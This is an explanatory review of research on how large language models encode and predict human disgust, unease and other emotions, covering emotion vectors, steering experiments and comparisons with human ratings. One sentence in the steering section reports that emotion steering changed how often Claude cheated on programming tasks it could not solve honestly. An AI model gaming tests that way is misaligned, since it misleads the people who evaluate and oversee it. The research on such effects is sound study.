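# How AI systems represent and infer human disgust, unease and other emotional and social judgements

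## What are disgust and unease, and what would it mean for a machine to grasp them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written by people, much of it about human reactions, including disgust, unease, shame and approval. Psychologists and computer scientists study how these models encode such reactions, how closely the models' judgements match people's, and how well a model can infer what a given person will feel. Disgust and unease make good test cases because they often don't match how dangerous the person believes something is.

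A guest who is served soup from a new, sterilised bedpan very probably won't want it, even knowing that it is as safe as soup from any pot. *Body, Psyche, and Culture* (Haidt, Rozin and colleagues, 1997) reports that Americans are often similarly reluctant to drink apple juice from a new bedpan, even though they know that nothing has contaminated it.

To predict that the guest will refuse the soup, a system needs some ordinary facts, such as what people use bedpans for. It also needs to know that an object's associations can put people off food that they themselves consider clean. A system that reasoned from microbiology alone would predict that the guest eats the soup. Some knowledge of manners helps too, since the guest may give a late lunch as an excuse and never mention the bedpan.

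### Core disgust, moral disgust and unease

Core disgust is revulsion at possible sources of contamination, such as rotten food or bodily fluids. Haidt and colleagues adopt Rozin and Fallon's earlier definition of it as "revulsion at the prospect of (oral) incorporation of an offensive object". An object is offensive in this sense if brief contact with it spoils food that was fine before. Food that only tastes bad doesn't have this effect, so someone who dislikes sprouts will still eat a potato that a sprout has touched. Americans who refuse a fried cockroach, or a lollipop that a healthy stranger has licked, are not objecting to the flavour.

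Contamination follows two rules that anthropologists first described in studies of magic. Under the law of contagion, things that have once touched go on affecting each other, and under the law of similarity, things that look alike are treated as alike. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, tested for both in 50 subjects. A drink became undesirable after a dead, sterilised cockroach had briefly touched it, and people turned down good fudge in the shape of dog faeces. Laundered shirts lost some of their appeal if a disliked person had once worn them. The researchers found evidence of the laws in all 50 subjects across their various measures, but this doesn't mean that every subject refused every item. Time's *Why We Get Disgusted* describes a talk at which Rozin dipped a sterilised cockroach into orange juice and offered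 the audience a sip, which nobody took.

The bedpan is an example of similarity, since nothing unclean has ever been in it. The similarity rule is less foolish than the word "magic" suggests, because things that look like dog faeces usually are dog faeces, as Strohminger (2014) points out in *Disgust Talked About*.

People develop disgust during childhood. Haidt and colleagues place the full response, including sensitivity to contamination, at around the age of five to seven, while Strohminger has disgust appearing at about three. It is hard to settle how much of it children learn from other people. It would be unwise to rely on evidence from feral children, because the two reviews cite the same book by Malson for opposite claims. Haidt and colleagues cite it for the finding that none of some 50 cases showed any disgust, while Strohminger, citing it through a later author, says such children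 do show it.

Moral disgust is revulsion at conduct that people see as degrading or impure. In everyday speech, people use the word "disgust" more broadly. Haidt and colleagues asked 24 students in Chicago to describe three events that had disgusted them, and 20 students in Hiroshima to do the same for *ken'o*, a Japanese word with a similar range. Core disgust, such as disgust at cockroaches, accounted for about a quarter of the answers in both cities. Social and moral events made up 70% in Chicago and 61% in Hiroshima. The Chicago students mostly described other people's cruelty and racism, while the Hiroshima students described everyday frustrations and their own failures, such as not finding their name on the list of people who had passed an entrance exam. The samples are tiny, but the difference is large enough to make it risky to treat "moral disgust" as one reaction with one set of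 causes.

Moral disgust may not be the same emotion as core disgust. Strohminger accepts that the link between them is more than a figure of speech, since the facial muscles people use on receiving an unfair offer overlap with those they use on tasting something bitter. But moral violations often provoke anger too, and Strohminger doubts that disgust has any single core. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* cites brain-imaging studies on both sides of the question. *Differential involvement of the senses in disgust memories* reports that, in people's memories of emotional events, moral disgust involved the senses in much the way that fear did, and differently from core disgust. *Microbes, mating, and morality* (2009) instead divides disgust into three kinds, concerning pathogens, mates and social conduct. Given this uncertainty, a model's success with disgust at spoiled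 food is weak evidence about how it will do with moral disgust.

Unease is mild, often unexplained discomfort when a situation seems wrong or possibly threatening, such as when a stranger stands a little too close in an otherwise empty lift. Unlike the soup guest, who can point at the bedpan, an uneasy person may have nothing to point at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) discusses states that seem to lack an object, which some philosophers class as moods. It describes the philosopher Carolyn Price's proposal that a mood has only a general object but "watches out" for particular ones, which fits unease rather well. Like disgust, unease can persist even when the person judges that nothing is wrong. The encyclopedia gives a similar example involving fear, in which someone on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon is afraid despite judging the platform to be safe.

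### Four accounts of emotion

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and the disagreement affects what a machine would have to get right. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, holds that evolution equipped people with a small set of separate emotions, which includes disgust, fear and anger but not unease. He argues that each is suited to a recurring life task and has its own facial signal, physiology and typical causes, and that all of them start quickly, pass soon and arise involuntarily. Ekman allows for variety within each emotion (he and a colleague had catalogued more than 60 expressions of anger) but maintains that every instance shares a common theme. He suggests that an onlooker can infer from a disgust face that the person has met something literally or metaphorically offensive and will probably turn away, though he conceded that systematic cross-cultural data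 for this claim was lacking. Critics also object to the evidence that such faces are universal, because observers in many studies judged posed photographs and chose from a short list of emotion words.

Other researchers describe feelings on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or calm it is). The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle on these axes, with "calm" on the pleasant, low-arousal side and "nervous" on the unpleasant, high-arousal side. The scheme is simple and easily represents vague states like unease. It works less well for disgust, which lands close to anger and fear even though people act quite differently in each state. Strohminger notes that most such schemes left disgust out or classed it as a mild form of anger or hatred. A system given only the two numbers could infer that the soup guest was unhappy,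 but not whether to expect a shouted complaint or a pushed-away bowl.

Appraisal theory holds that emotions depend on how a person evaluates a situation, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Magda Arnold, who introduced the idea in 1960, proposed that people judge whether a thing is good or bad, whether it is present or absent, and how easy it is to attain or avoid. Later theorists added more dimensions. *Too Categorical to be Human*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, uses 17, including pleasantness and effort. The guest might appraise the situation as unpleasant, quite certain, easy to avoid and the host's fault. Unease would presumably score much lower on certainty. A long-standing objection is that people's reports of their appraisals reveal what they believe makes an emotion fitting, which may not be what caused it. This is less of a problem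 for studying language models than for psychology, because text contains people's beliefs about which feelings fit which situations.

Constructionists, of whom the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, hold that a person always has some bodily feeling, roughly a blend of valence and arousal, and that the brain uses learned concepts to interpret that feeling in its setting. When the brain applies the concept "disgust", the person experiences disgust. On this account, neither disgust nor fear is a fixed program in the brain. An emotion concept also covers varied cases. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* observes that fears of heights, spiders and social encounters have different features.

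*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes evidence for this variety. The study recorded people's physiology in daily life and prompted them for a report when their cardiac activity changed markedly without movement. Similar bodily patterns accompanied different feelings and emotion words. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* adds that researchers have yet to find a reliable "fingerprint" for any specific emotion, though some analyses of the brain and body data give more support to the idea that such fingerprints exist. Critics object that the theory makes it impossible to mislabel one's own emotion and implies that infants have none. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* questions the theory's heavy reliance on interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily state, and ties emotion to rewards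 and punishers instead. If the constructionists are even half right, three guests disgusted by the same soup may respond differently, and a system that could recognize only the textbook facial expression might detect disgust in the one who gags but miss it in the one who laughs and the one who goes quiet.

### How a language model comes by its knowledge of reactions

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous collection of books, news, conversations and forum posts.

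Predicting text well often requires some grasp of what the people in it feel, even though nothing in the training procedure mentions emotion. Suppose a story has a nephew ladling soup from a bedpan while his aunt looks on. "She asked for a second helping" and "she put down her spoon" are both good English, so a model that favours the likelier sentence must have learned something about how people react to soup from a bedpan. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument by noting that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

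This is a reason to expect models to track feelings, but experiments have to test whether they do and in what form. The training also rewards accuracy about what people *write*, and characters in fiction may well recoil more dramatically than people at real dinner tables.

In post-training, developers teach the model to write the replies of a particular character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist writing a character. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people during pretraining. The assistant may therefore express worry or distaste that nobody deliberately trained into it.

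Researchers can study a model's activations as well as the words it produces. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, one list for each token at each layer. A single number may mean nothing by itself, but a pattern across the list may appear when a passage involves disgust and fade when it doesn't. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted such patterns, called emotion vectors, for 171 emotion words.

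### Representing a reaction, predicting it and having it

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that a model has a concept of disgust, that it knows what disgusts people, and that it finds things disgusting. Each needs different evidence.

To represent disgust, a model must have an internal state that stands for it. Evidence for that state would be a pattern of activations that appears for the bedpan, the cockroach and the fudge, including in passages that never use the word "disgust". Researchers should also be able to alter the pattern and see the output change accordingly, because otherwise it could be a by-product with no effect. *Too Categorical to be Human* explains that emotion in people is spread widely across the brain and offers no equivalent pattern to compare, so it compares people's and models' ratings of the same situations instead.

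Predicting disgust means correctly forecasting what people will feel or do. A printed table of dishes and refusal rates could do this without having a concept of disgust. Researchers can test a model's predictions by comparing them with people's actual responses, but the kind of response matters. A self-report records what a person says they felt, while a third-party judgement records what someone else infers they felt. Behaviour, such as refusing a dish, is a third kind of evidence. Many of the datasets that researchers use contain only third-party judgements, so a model can agree with them very closely and share the observers' mistakes.

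People can predict disgust without feeling it. Strohminger notes that regular exposure to corpses and the sick dulls people's disgust, so a nurse may feel little at the sight of a full bedpan and still know exactly how a visitor will react. The visitor also has the emotion, but theorists have long argued over which parts of an emotion are essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an evaluation, a change in the body, a feeling, an expression, a tendency to act and a shift of attention. There is a strong case that the bodily part is essential to core disgust, which *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust* treats as a close collaboration between brain and body. A language model has no stomach, and how much that matters is disputed.

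A model might still have what Sofroniew and colleagues call functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's. They say that such states do not imply subjective experience. A chatbot's remark that it finds a soup revolting is weak evidence for or against such experience, because the text it learned from contains many similar remarks by people.

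A group's average reaction is easier to predict than one person's. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, 72 people in the United States imagined everyday situations, each with a named emotion, and rated them on the 17 appraisal dimensions. When the researchers split the participants at random into two halves, the halves' average profiles for each emotion correlated at 0.911, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement on particular situations was far lower. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how reliably raters agree, was 0.441 for the average of the three or four people who rated each situation, which implies roughly 0.18 for a single rater. Noise explains only part of this disagreement, because people also differ from one another in consistent ways. A person's departures from the average in one half of the situations predicted their departures in the other half, with a correlation of 0.66.

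A model could therefore reproduce the average almost perfectly and be of little use to a host who wants to know about one guest, because that requires information about the guest. Haidt's *The Disgust Scale Home Page* describes a questionnaire that measures how easily a person feels disgust, and cites research in which the scores predicted who would go through with disgusting tasks. Strohminger mentions a more direct measure for people with a fear of spiders. A spider touches a cookie, that cookie touches another, and so on, and the experimenter counts how many cookies it takes before the person will eat one.

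## How does a language model encode emotion concepts internally?

Researchers have two main ways to look for a concept such as disgust in a model's activations. In probing, they find a pattern that accompanies one emotion across many passages, then measure how strongly it appears when the model reads new text. In steering, they add the pattern to the activations while the model is running and see how the output changes.

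Sofroniew and colleagues used both methods in their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) calls the study the most extensive account to date of emotion representations in a language model. Hollowell repeated part of it on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with public weights, using a version not trained as an assistant.

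### Building an emotion vector

The Anthropic researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "disgusted", "horrified" and "uneasy". They had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to show the feeling in other ways, such as a nervous character who keeps wiping his palms on his jeans or a surprised one who lets a pencil roll off the table.

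The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. The opening words of a story may not show what anybody feels, so the researchers averaged each story's activations only from the 50th token onward. They averaged these results across all the stories for each emotion, which gave one list of numbers for "disgusted", another for "uneasy", and so on.

These lists have a lot in common, because every story is a paragraph of English fiction about somebody in a situation. Subtracting the mean across all the emotions removes what they share. The invented figures below show the procedure for a model with three emotions and only two numbers per activation. (Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 at each layer.)

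| Stories | Average activations | After subtracting the mean, (4, 5) | After removing the neutral direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | (7, 6) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Uneasy | (5, 5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Calm | (0, 4) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) |

The last column corrects for differences between stories that have nothing to do with emotion. Stories about one emotion may, for example, contain more dialogue than the rest. The researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions along which these varied most, taking enough to cover half of the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector. In the example, neutral text varies only in the second number, so that number becomes zero. The researchers report that their main findings held without this step.

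To measure "disgusted" in a new passage, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector, here (3, 0), and add the results. A passage with activations (6, 9) scores 3 × 6 + 0 × 9 = 18, while one with (2, 9) scores only 6. Steering adds the vector to the activations, which turns (2, 9) into (5, 9). The later layers then process the passage as if it were more disgusting.

In the table, unease looks like a weak form of disgust only because a single number is left to distinguish them. With thousands of numbers, the two vectors can point in quite different directions, and experiments are needed to find out how close they are.

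### Do the vectors respond to meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the vectors on a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories. Each vector scored highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also calculated which words each vector would make the model more likely to produce. For "sad", the words included "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

Hollowell identified the token on which each of Gemma's emotion vectors scored highest. For at least 52% of the vectors, that token carried no concept of its own. Even in documents that contained the vector's own emotion word, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This suggests that the vectors respond to more than emotion words, but also that a highlighted word in a figure may not be what the vector represents.

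A better test keeps the words almost constant and changes what they imply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol (paracetamol, a painkiller that is poisonous in overdose) for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. They measured activity on the last token before Claude's reply and found that the "afraid" vector became steadily more active, and the "calm" vector less active, as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

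In a second version, the user feels great, says all the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. In the early layers, the "terrified" vector did not differ systematically between the two doses, but in the later layers it was clearly higher for 8,000 mg. The vector seems to have reflected the danger of the situation, which the model could only work out by combining the number with the drug. It can't have reflected only the user's feelings, because the difference already appeared within the user's own cheerful message.

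The number 8,000 can be frightening as a dose but not as a count of steps walked, so the dose prompts are good evidence that these vectors respond to an interpretation of the text. However, that evidence only concerns fear. Disgust isn't among the 12 emotions that the researchers used to illustrate most of their tests, so the main reason to trust the "disgusted" vector is that the same procedure produced it.

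### Pleasantness, intensity and everything else

The researchers next compared the 171 vectors. Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, pointed in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness pointed in roughly opposite ones. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the main differences. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

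The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, position on this component correlated with rated pleasantness (r = 0.81). The second component separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones, and correlated with rated arousal (r = 0.66). The model thus roughly reproduces the circle of valence and arousal that psychologists have found in people's ratings.

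Hollowell's replication supports the valence result more firmly than the arousal result. In Gemma, the correlation with valence was 0.72 and stayed stable when Hollowell changed the number of emotions or the layer. The correlation with arousal reached 0.67, almost exactly the figure for Claude, but only with all 171 emotions and only in the late layers, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. This version of Gemma had only been pretrained, so at least the valence structure doesn't depend on training a model to be a pleasant assistant.

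In Claude, the two components together account for about 41% of the variation among the vectors. One would expect the difference between disgust and fear to lie in the remaining 59% or so.

### Where disgust and unease fall

An appendix to the Claude study sorts the 171 words into ten clusters using k-means, which places each word's vector in the cluster whose average is closest. Claude named the clusters. The words most relevant to disgust and unease were grouped as follows.

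| Cluster | Size | Relevant members |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | disgusted, horrified, disturbed, uneasy, unnerved, unsettled |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | contemptuous, disdainful, scornful, offended, indignant |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | ashamed, humiliated, troubled |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | suspicious, vigilant, paranoid |

The clusters are only weak evidence that Claude represents disgust as related to unease and both as separate from contempt. Fear and Overwhelm is the largest of the ten clusters, and it also contains words as varied as "amazed", "embarrassed" and "puzzled". The cluster boundaries may not be very firm either. When Hollowell reran the same method on Gemma's vectors from different random starting points, about a third of the assignments changed.

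Other studies have found that disgust groups with different emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) prompted two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, to name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the models' activations, and treated pairs that were harder to separate as closer together. Disgust grouped with sadness and anger. Sofroniew and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zhang and Zhong in which the representations of disgust and anger overlapped.

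The text may be part of the explanation, since people on Reddit are often disgusted *with* somebody, which is close to being angry with them. Choi and Weber's models also classified only about 19% and 14% of comments correctly, and the analysis used only those comments. It would be unwise to say that language models in general group disgust with fear or with anger until somebody runs the same texts through all of these models.

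Claude's "disgusted" vector may mainly represent moral disgust, or a blend of moral and core disgust, because of the stories used to derive it. The 100 story topics are mostly social predicaments, such as a student accused of plagiarism, two strangers who discover that they are dating the same person, or an artist who finds that someone has tattooed their work. None is about spoiled food or bodily waste. A writer could add something rotten (one topic involves a house that used to be a crime scene), but most of the disgust in these stories must be at people and what they have done. The published clusters can't be used to tell which kind of disgust the vector represents, because the list of emotions has only one word for both.

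Representations of unease were also active in text where any unease would be the assistant's own. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "unsettled" vector became active when Claude repeatedly rechecked its answers during a long chain of reasoning. When the researchers sent Claude extravagant praise, the "uneasy" and "troubled" vectors were more active after post-training than before. The post-trained model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, whereas the earlier version sounded flattered.

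### Other models and other languages

A map built from stories a model wrote might reflect how that model tends to write stories. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, addressed a version of this worry some months before the Claude study. They worked with three families of smaller models: Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They found the emotional directions using neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions, so that emotion would be the main difference. They then tested those directions on eight datasets of text written by people.

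The datasets cover English and five other languages, and include tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube comments, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, the researchers compared its average position in the human text with its position in the artificial text using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarities ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, with little difference between English and the other languages.

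A control test applied the same kind of match to school mathematics problems, which should contain very little emotion. The match distorted the distances between examples by a factor of about 29. For emotional texts, the average factor was fairly close to the ideal of 1 in most of the models. The exception was the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, in which about half the layers showed heavy distortion.

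Similar directions don't guarantee that a model can tell which emotion a given passage expresses. Simple classifiers applied to the activations picked the right emotion in only 39% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the language group, which is above chance but far from reliable. Averages can line up closely even when individual passages vary widely around them.

Reichman and colleagues also found a different set of axes. The first again resembled valence, but the second looked more like dominance, or how much control a person has. The third resembled the urge to approach or avoid something, and arousal came fourth. They concede that these labels are approximate. Their results may differ from Claude's because the models differ, but they also used fewer emotions (nine, against 171 for Claude), and leaving emotions out can easily change which differences between them look largest.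 The studies clearly agree only on valence.

In the base Llama model, information about emotion seems to be spread across the network rather than handled by a small set of neurons. Reichman and colleagues counted the neurons whose response sharply distinguished one emotion from the others. For the six basic emotions, including disgust, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer met this criterion. This is one reason researchers look for directions, to which many neurons contribute, rather than for a disgust neuron.

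### How much could word associations explain?

Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the map of emotions. They expected that a much simpler system might produce a similar map from their stories, or even from the emotion words alone. They treated the match with human ratings as a sanity check.

The simpler system is a set of word embeddings. In static embeddings, the oldest kind, each word has one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. "Rancid" and "gag" get similar lists because they tend to appear near the same words. "Sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". To represent a whole story, the system averages the lists for the story's words and ignores their order.

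Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this approach to emotion. The stories from the Claude study are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a different model. Barenholtz built the emotion directions in almost the same way as the Claude study, but from averaged word embeddings, and tested them on stories about topics not used to build them. The directions identified the right emotion for between 41% and 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% by chance. Directions built only from the emotion words themselves were correct for 28% to 33%.

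This sort of explanation is still possible despite the ban on naming the emotion, which was meant to rule it out. A story about disgust that never uses the word will still mention things like wrinkled noses and pushed-away plates. Similarly, Barenholtz found that deleting every Reddit comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym hardly affected performance.

Gemma first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, much like a static embedding. Hollowell found that emotion vectors at that stage already correlated with human ratings of valence (pleasantness) at 0.48, and that the correlation rose to 0.72 by two thirds of the way through the model. For arousal (intensity), it rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Much of the information about pleasantness is therefore already in the vocabulary, while the model has to work out intensity mostly from context.

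Static embeddings are a crude tool, and language models may still have something better than word associations. A model with a rich concept of disgust would presumably produce the same map, but a model without one might produce it too. The dose prompts are better evidence than the correlation of 0.81 that models go beyond word associations because, as Barenholtz points out, averaged word embeddings have no way of combining "8,000" with "Tylenol".

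A similar test for disgust could use two nearly identical stories about the same soup in a bedpan. The bedpan would be new in one story and borrowed from a hospital ward in the other. The "disgusted" vector should be active in both, but more strongly in the second.

### Whose emotion, and for how long?

A conversation usually involves more than one person's feelings, so it matters whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion would probably differ from the emotion expressed in a sensible reply. In one, the user has just put their entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency on a colleague's recommendation. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply.

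Scores taken at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those taken just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The scores from just before the reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content (r = 0.87) than those from the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The researchers conclude that the vectors are local, meaning that they represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming words. If Claude is writing a story, for example, the vectors represent the character's feelings for as long as those matter to the text.

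Earlier context can still affect how active an emotion vector is later in a text. In another test, a user said that things had been really hard in their marriage in one version and really good in the other, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was less active throughout the description of the party if the marriage had been hard. When a text introduced two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, even with just "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again.

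The model also has separate directions for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. The researchers generated dialogues in which each party had a randomly chosen emotion, and extracted vectors for both. The direction for "the present speaker is angry" was nearly at right angles to the one for "the other speaker is angry". This held regardless of which party was the human and which was the assistant, and also when the researchers renamed them Person 1 and Person 2. In these tests, the researchers found no emotion vectors reserved for Claude itself.

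Steering shows how the two sets differ. When the researchers gave Claude a plain greeting and added the present speaker's "afraid" vector, Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the vector for a frightened *other* speaker, it offered reassurance. The second set seems to partly encode how one person reacts to another, and most of the reactions make sense. For example, the vector for an angry other speaker is closest to "sorry" and "guilty" in the present one. A few are odd, such as those to a happy other speaker, where the closest matches are "astonished", "disgusted" and "horrified". This could be a by-product of the random pairing, which forced the model to write scenes that rarely occur, and the researchers warn that the dialogues may have introduced such distortions.

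People's emotions usually last longer than a sentence. Someone disgusted by a meal can stay disgusted after the conversation changes topic. The researchers therefore looked for a lasting direction that would represent a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant there. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers expressed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something else.

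The classifier did well on new examples of the same kinds of dialogue. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the speaker was hiding it, and in 39% where the speaker was discussing a neutral topic (chance was about 7%). But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it scored highest contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form this method misses, or Claude may not need one, since a language model can look back at the earlier text whenever the emotion becomes relevant again.

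The search did find what the researchers call emotion deflection vectors, which are most active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, as with the soup guest who blames a late lunch. The one for anger responds to people saying that they are not angry when they have every reason to be. In one steering test, a man whose grandmother has died normally tells a friend that he feels lost without her. With the deflection vector for sadness added, he says that he's fine and just needs to be alone. These vectors point in very different directions from the ordinary emotion vectors, so the model doesn't appear to represent concealed sadness as just a fainter version of sadness. The deflection vectors also respond to some strongly positive prompts, and the researchers could not explain why.

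### What happens when researchers add a vector

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the emotion vectors by examining how the vectors affect its stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings, and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They used the results to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

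The emotion vectors predicted these scores fairly well. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Among the exceptions, working on something boring activated "blissful" far more than openly admitting to being uncertain or wrong, which was Claude's favourite activity.

Next, the researchers added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would win about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 and about 15% after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the better a vector had predicted preferences before steering, the more it shifted them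 (r = 0.85).

This is strong evidence that the vectors can influence what Claude chooses, but how they do so is less clear. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half as large as the model's typical activations. In another test, they asked Claude to describe helping someone defraud the elderly. With the "blissful" vector added at 0.3, Claude called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and spoke only of making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was, rather than finding it more attractive. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of its input.

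The experiment also doesn't show that each emotion has its own effect. How well a vector predicted preferences depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76), so a system that represented only good and bad feelings might have given similar results. This is a serious gap for disgust, because pleasantness alone doesn't distinguish it from fear.

In the preference experiment, the correlation between vectors and preferences was about the same in every layer the researchers examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Probing therefore needs steering as a check, because a probe can find information in a layer where changing that information makes little difference.

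Steering with certain emotion vectors changed Claude's preferences and how often it misbehaved in tests, for example by cheating on programming tasks it could not solve honestly.

Reichman and colleagues steered models toward disgust and other emotions by training a small additional network for each emotion to adjust the activations. They then asked the model which emotion a passage expressed. Before the adjustment, Llama almost never answered "disgust" for the English passages. Afterwards it did so 88% of the time, while OLMo did so 99% of the time and Ministral 96%. The adjustment left most of the passage's meaning intact by the researchers' measure.

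The additional network was trained to make the model produce the word "disgust", so these percentages show only that a modest change to the activations is enough to produce that answer. The model may use different directions when it recognises disgust unaided. Vectors like those in the Claude study are better evidence of which directions it uses, since they come from averaging over stories and nobody adjusted them to produce a particular output.

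Steering experiments don't show whether a model feels anything, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". A narrower question is whether a model uses a concept of disgust to predict what people will do. To test this, researchers could subtract the "disgusted" vector while the model reads about the bedpan, then ask it whether the guest will eat the soup. If the model still predicted a refusal, it would have to be relying on something other than that vector.

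## Do models rate and sort emotions as people do?

Researchers can also study models through their outputs, by asking models and people to rate the same things. Psychologists have collected such ratings from people for decades. Volunteers look at a word or picture and rate, for example, how much it disgusts them on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average becomes the item's standard score. A model that has learned what generally disgusts people should give ratings close to these averages.

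### Ratings of words and pictures

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, tested five models on a collection of English words and two collections of pictures. They ran each model 20 times to imitate a panel of 20 raters. GPT-4o's ratings were generally the closest to people's. For the words, its ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with the human averages at between 0.89 and 0.93. Agreement was weaker for arousal, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.79 on the words and the lowest for any model on any collection was 0.59.

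A model might match people's emotion ratings by remembering published ones. Romeo and Testolin (2025) reduced this risk in *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* by using a picture collection available only on request. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pretend to be volunteers in a psychology experiment, and asked each question ten times. For six emotions, the rank correlations with average human ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.63 to 0.86 for Claude and 0.73 to 0.86 for Gemini. The intraclass correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.85 for disgust, compared with 0.90 for happiness, 0.71 for anger and 0.67 for surprise.

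Newer models do better still. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on three picture collections. The model's disgust ratings correlated with people's at 0.96 for a set of AI-generated images, 0.92 for pictures from the collection that Romeo and Testolin used, and 0.86 for the International Affective Picture System. The score on the AI-generated images could hardly be higher, since the average ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated at 0.98. On the same images, the model's arousal ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39. The two halves of the panel correlated at only 0.69 on arousal, so the model's low score is partly due to people disagreeing about what the question means.

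Sorting can be harder than rating. When Nowicki and colleagues asked models to name the one emotion that people had rated highest for each picture, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for disgust was 85% on the AI-generated images and 83% on the collection from the earlier study, but only 57% on the International Affective Picture System. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 100% being perfect.) The researchers suggest that disgust and fear are easier to infer from pictures than surprise, because their causes are more often visible. A wound or a filthy toilet is also easier to show in a photograph than the betrayal of a friend, so these scores are much better evidence about core disgust than about moral disgust.

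### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose people rate their disgust at three dishes as 2, 3 and 4 out of 7 on average, and a model gives 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 1, because the model's scores rise by two points for every one-point rise in people's. But the model's scores are two points too high on average, and it gives the highest possible score to a dish that people find moderately disgusting.

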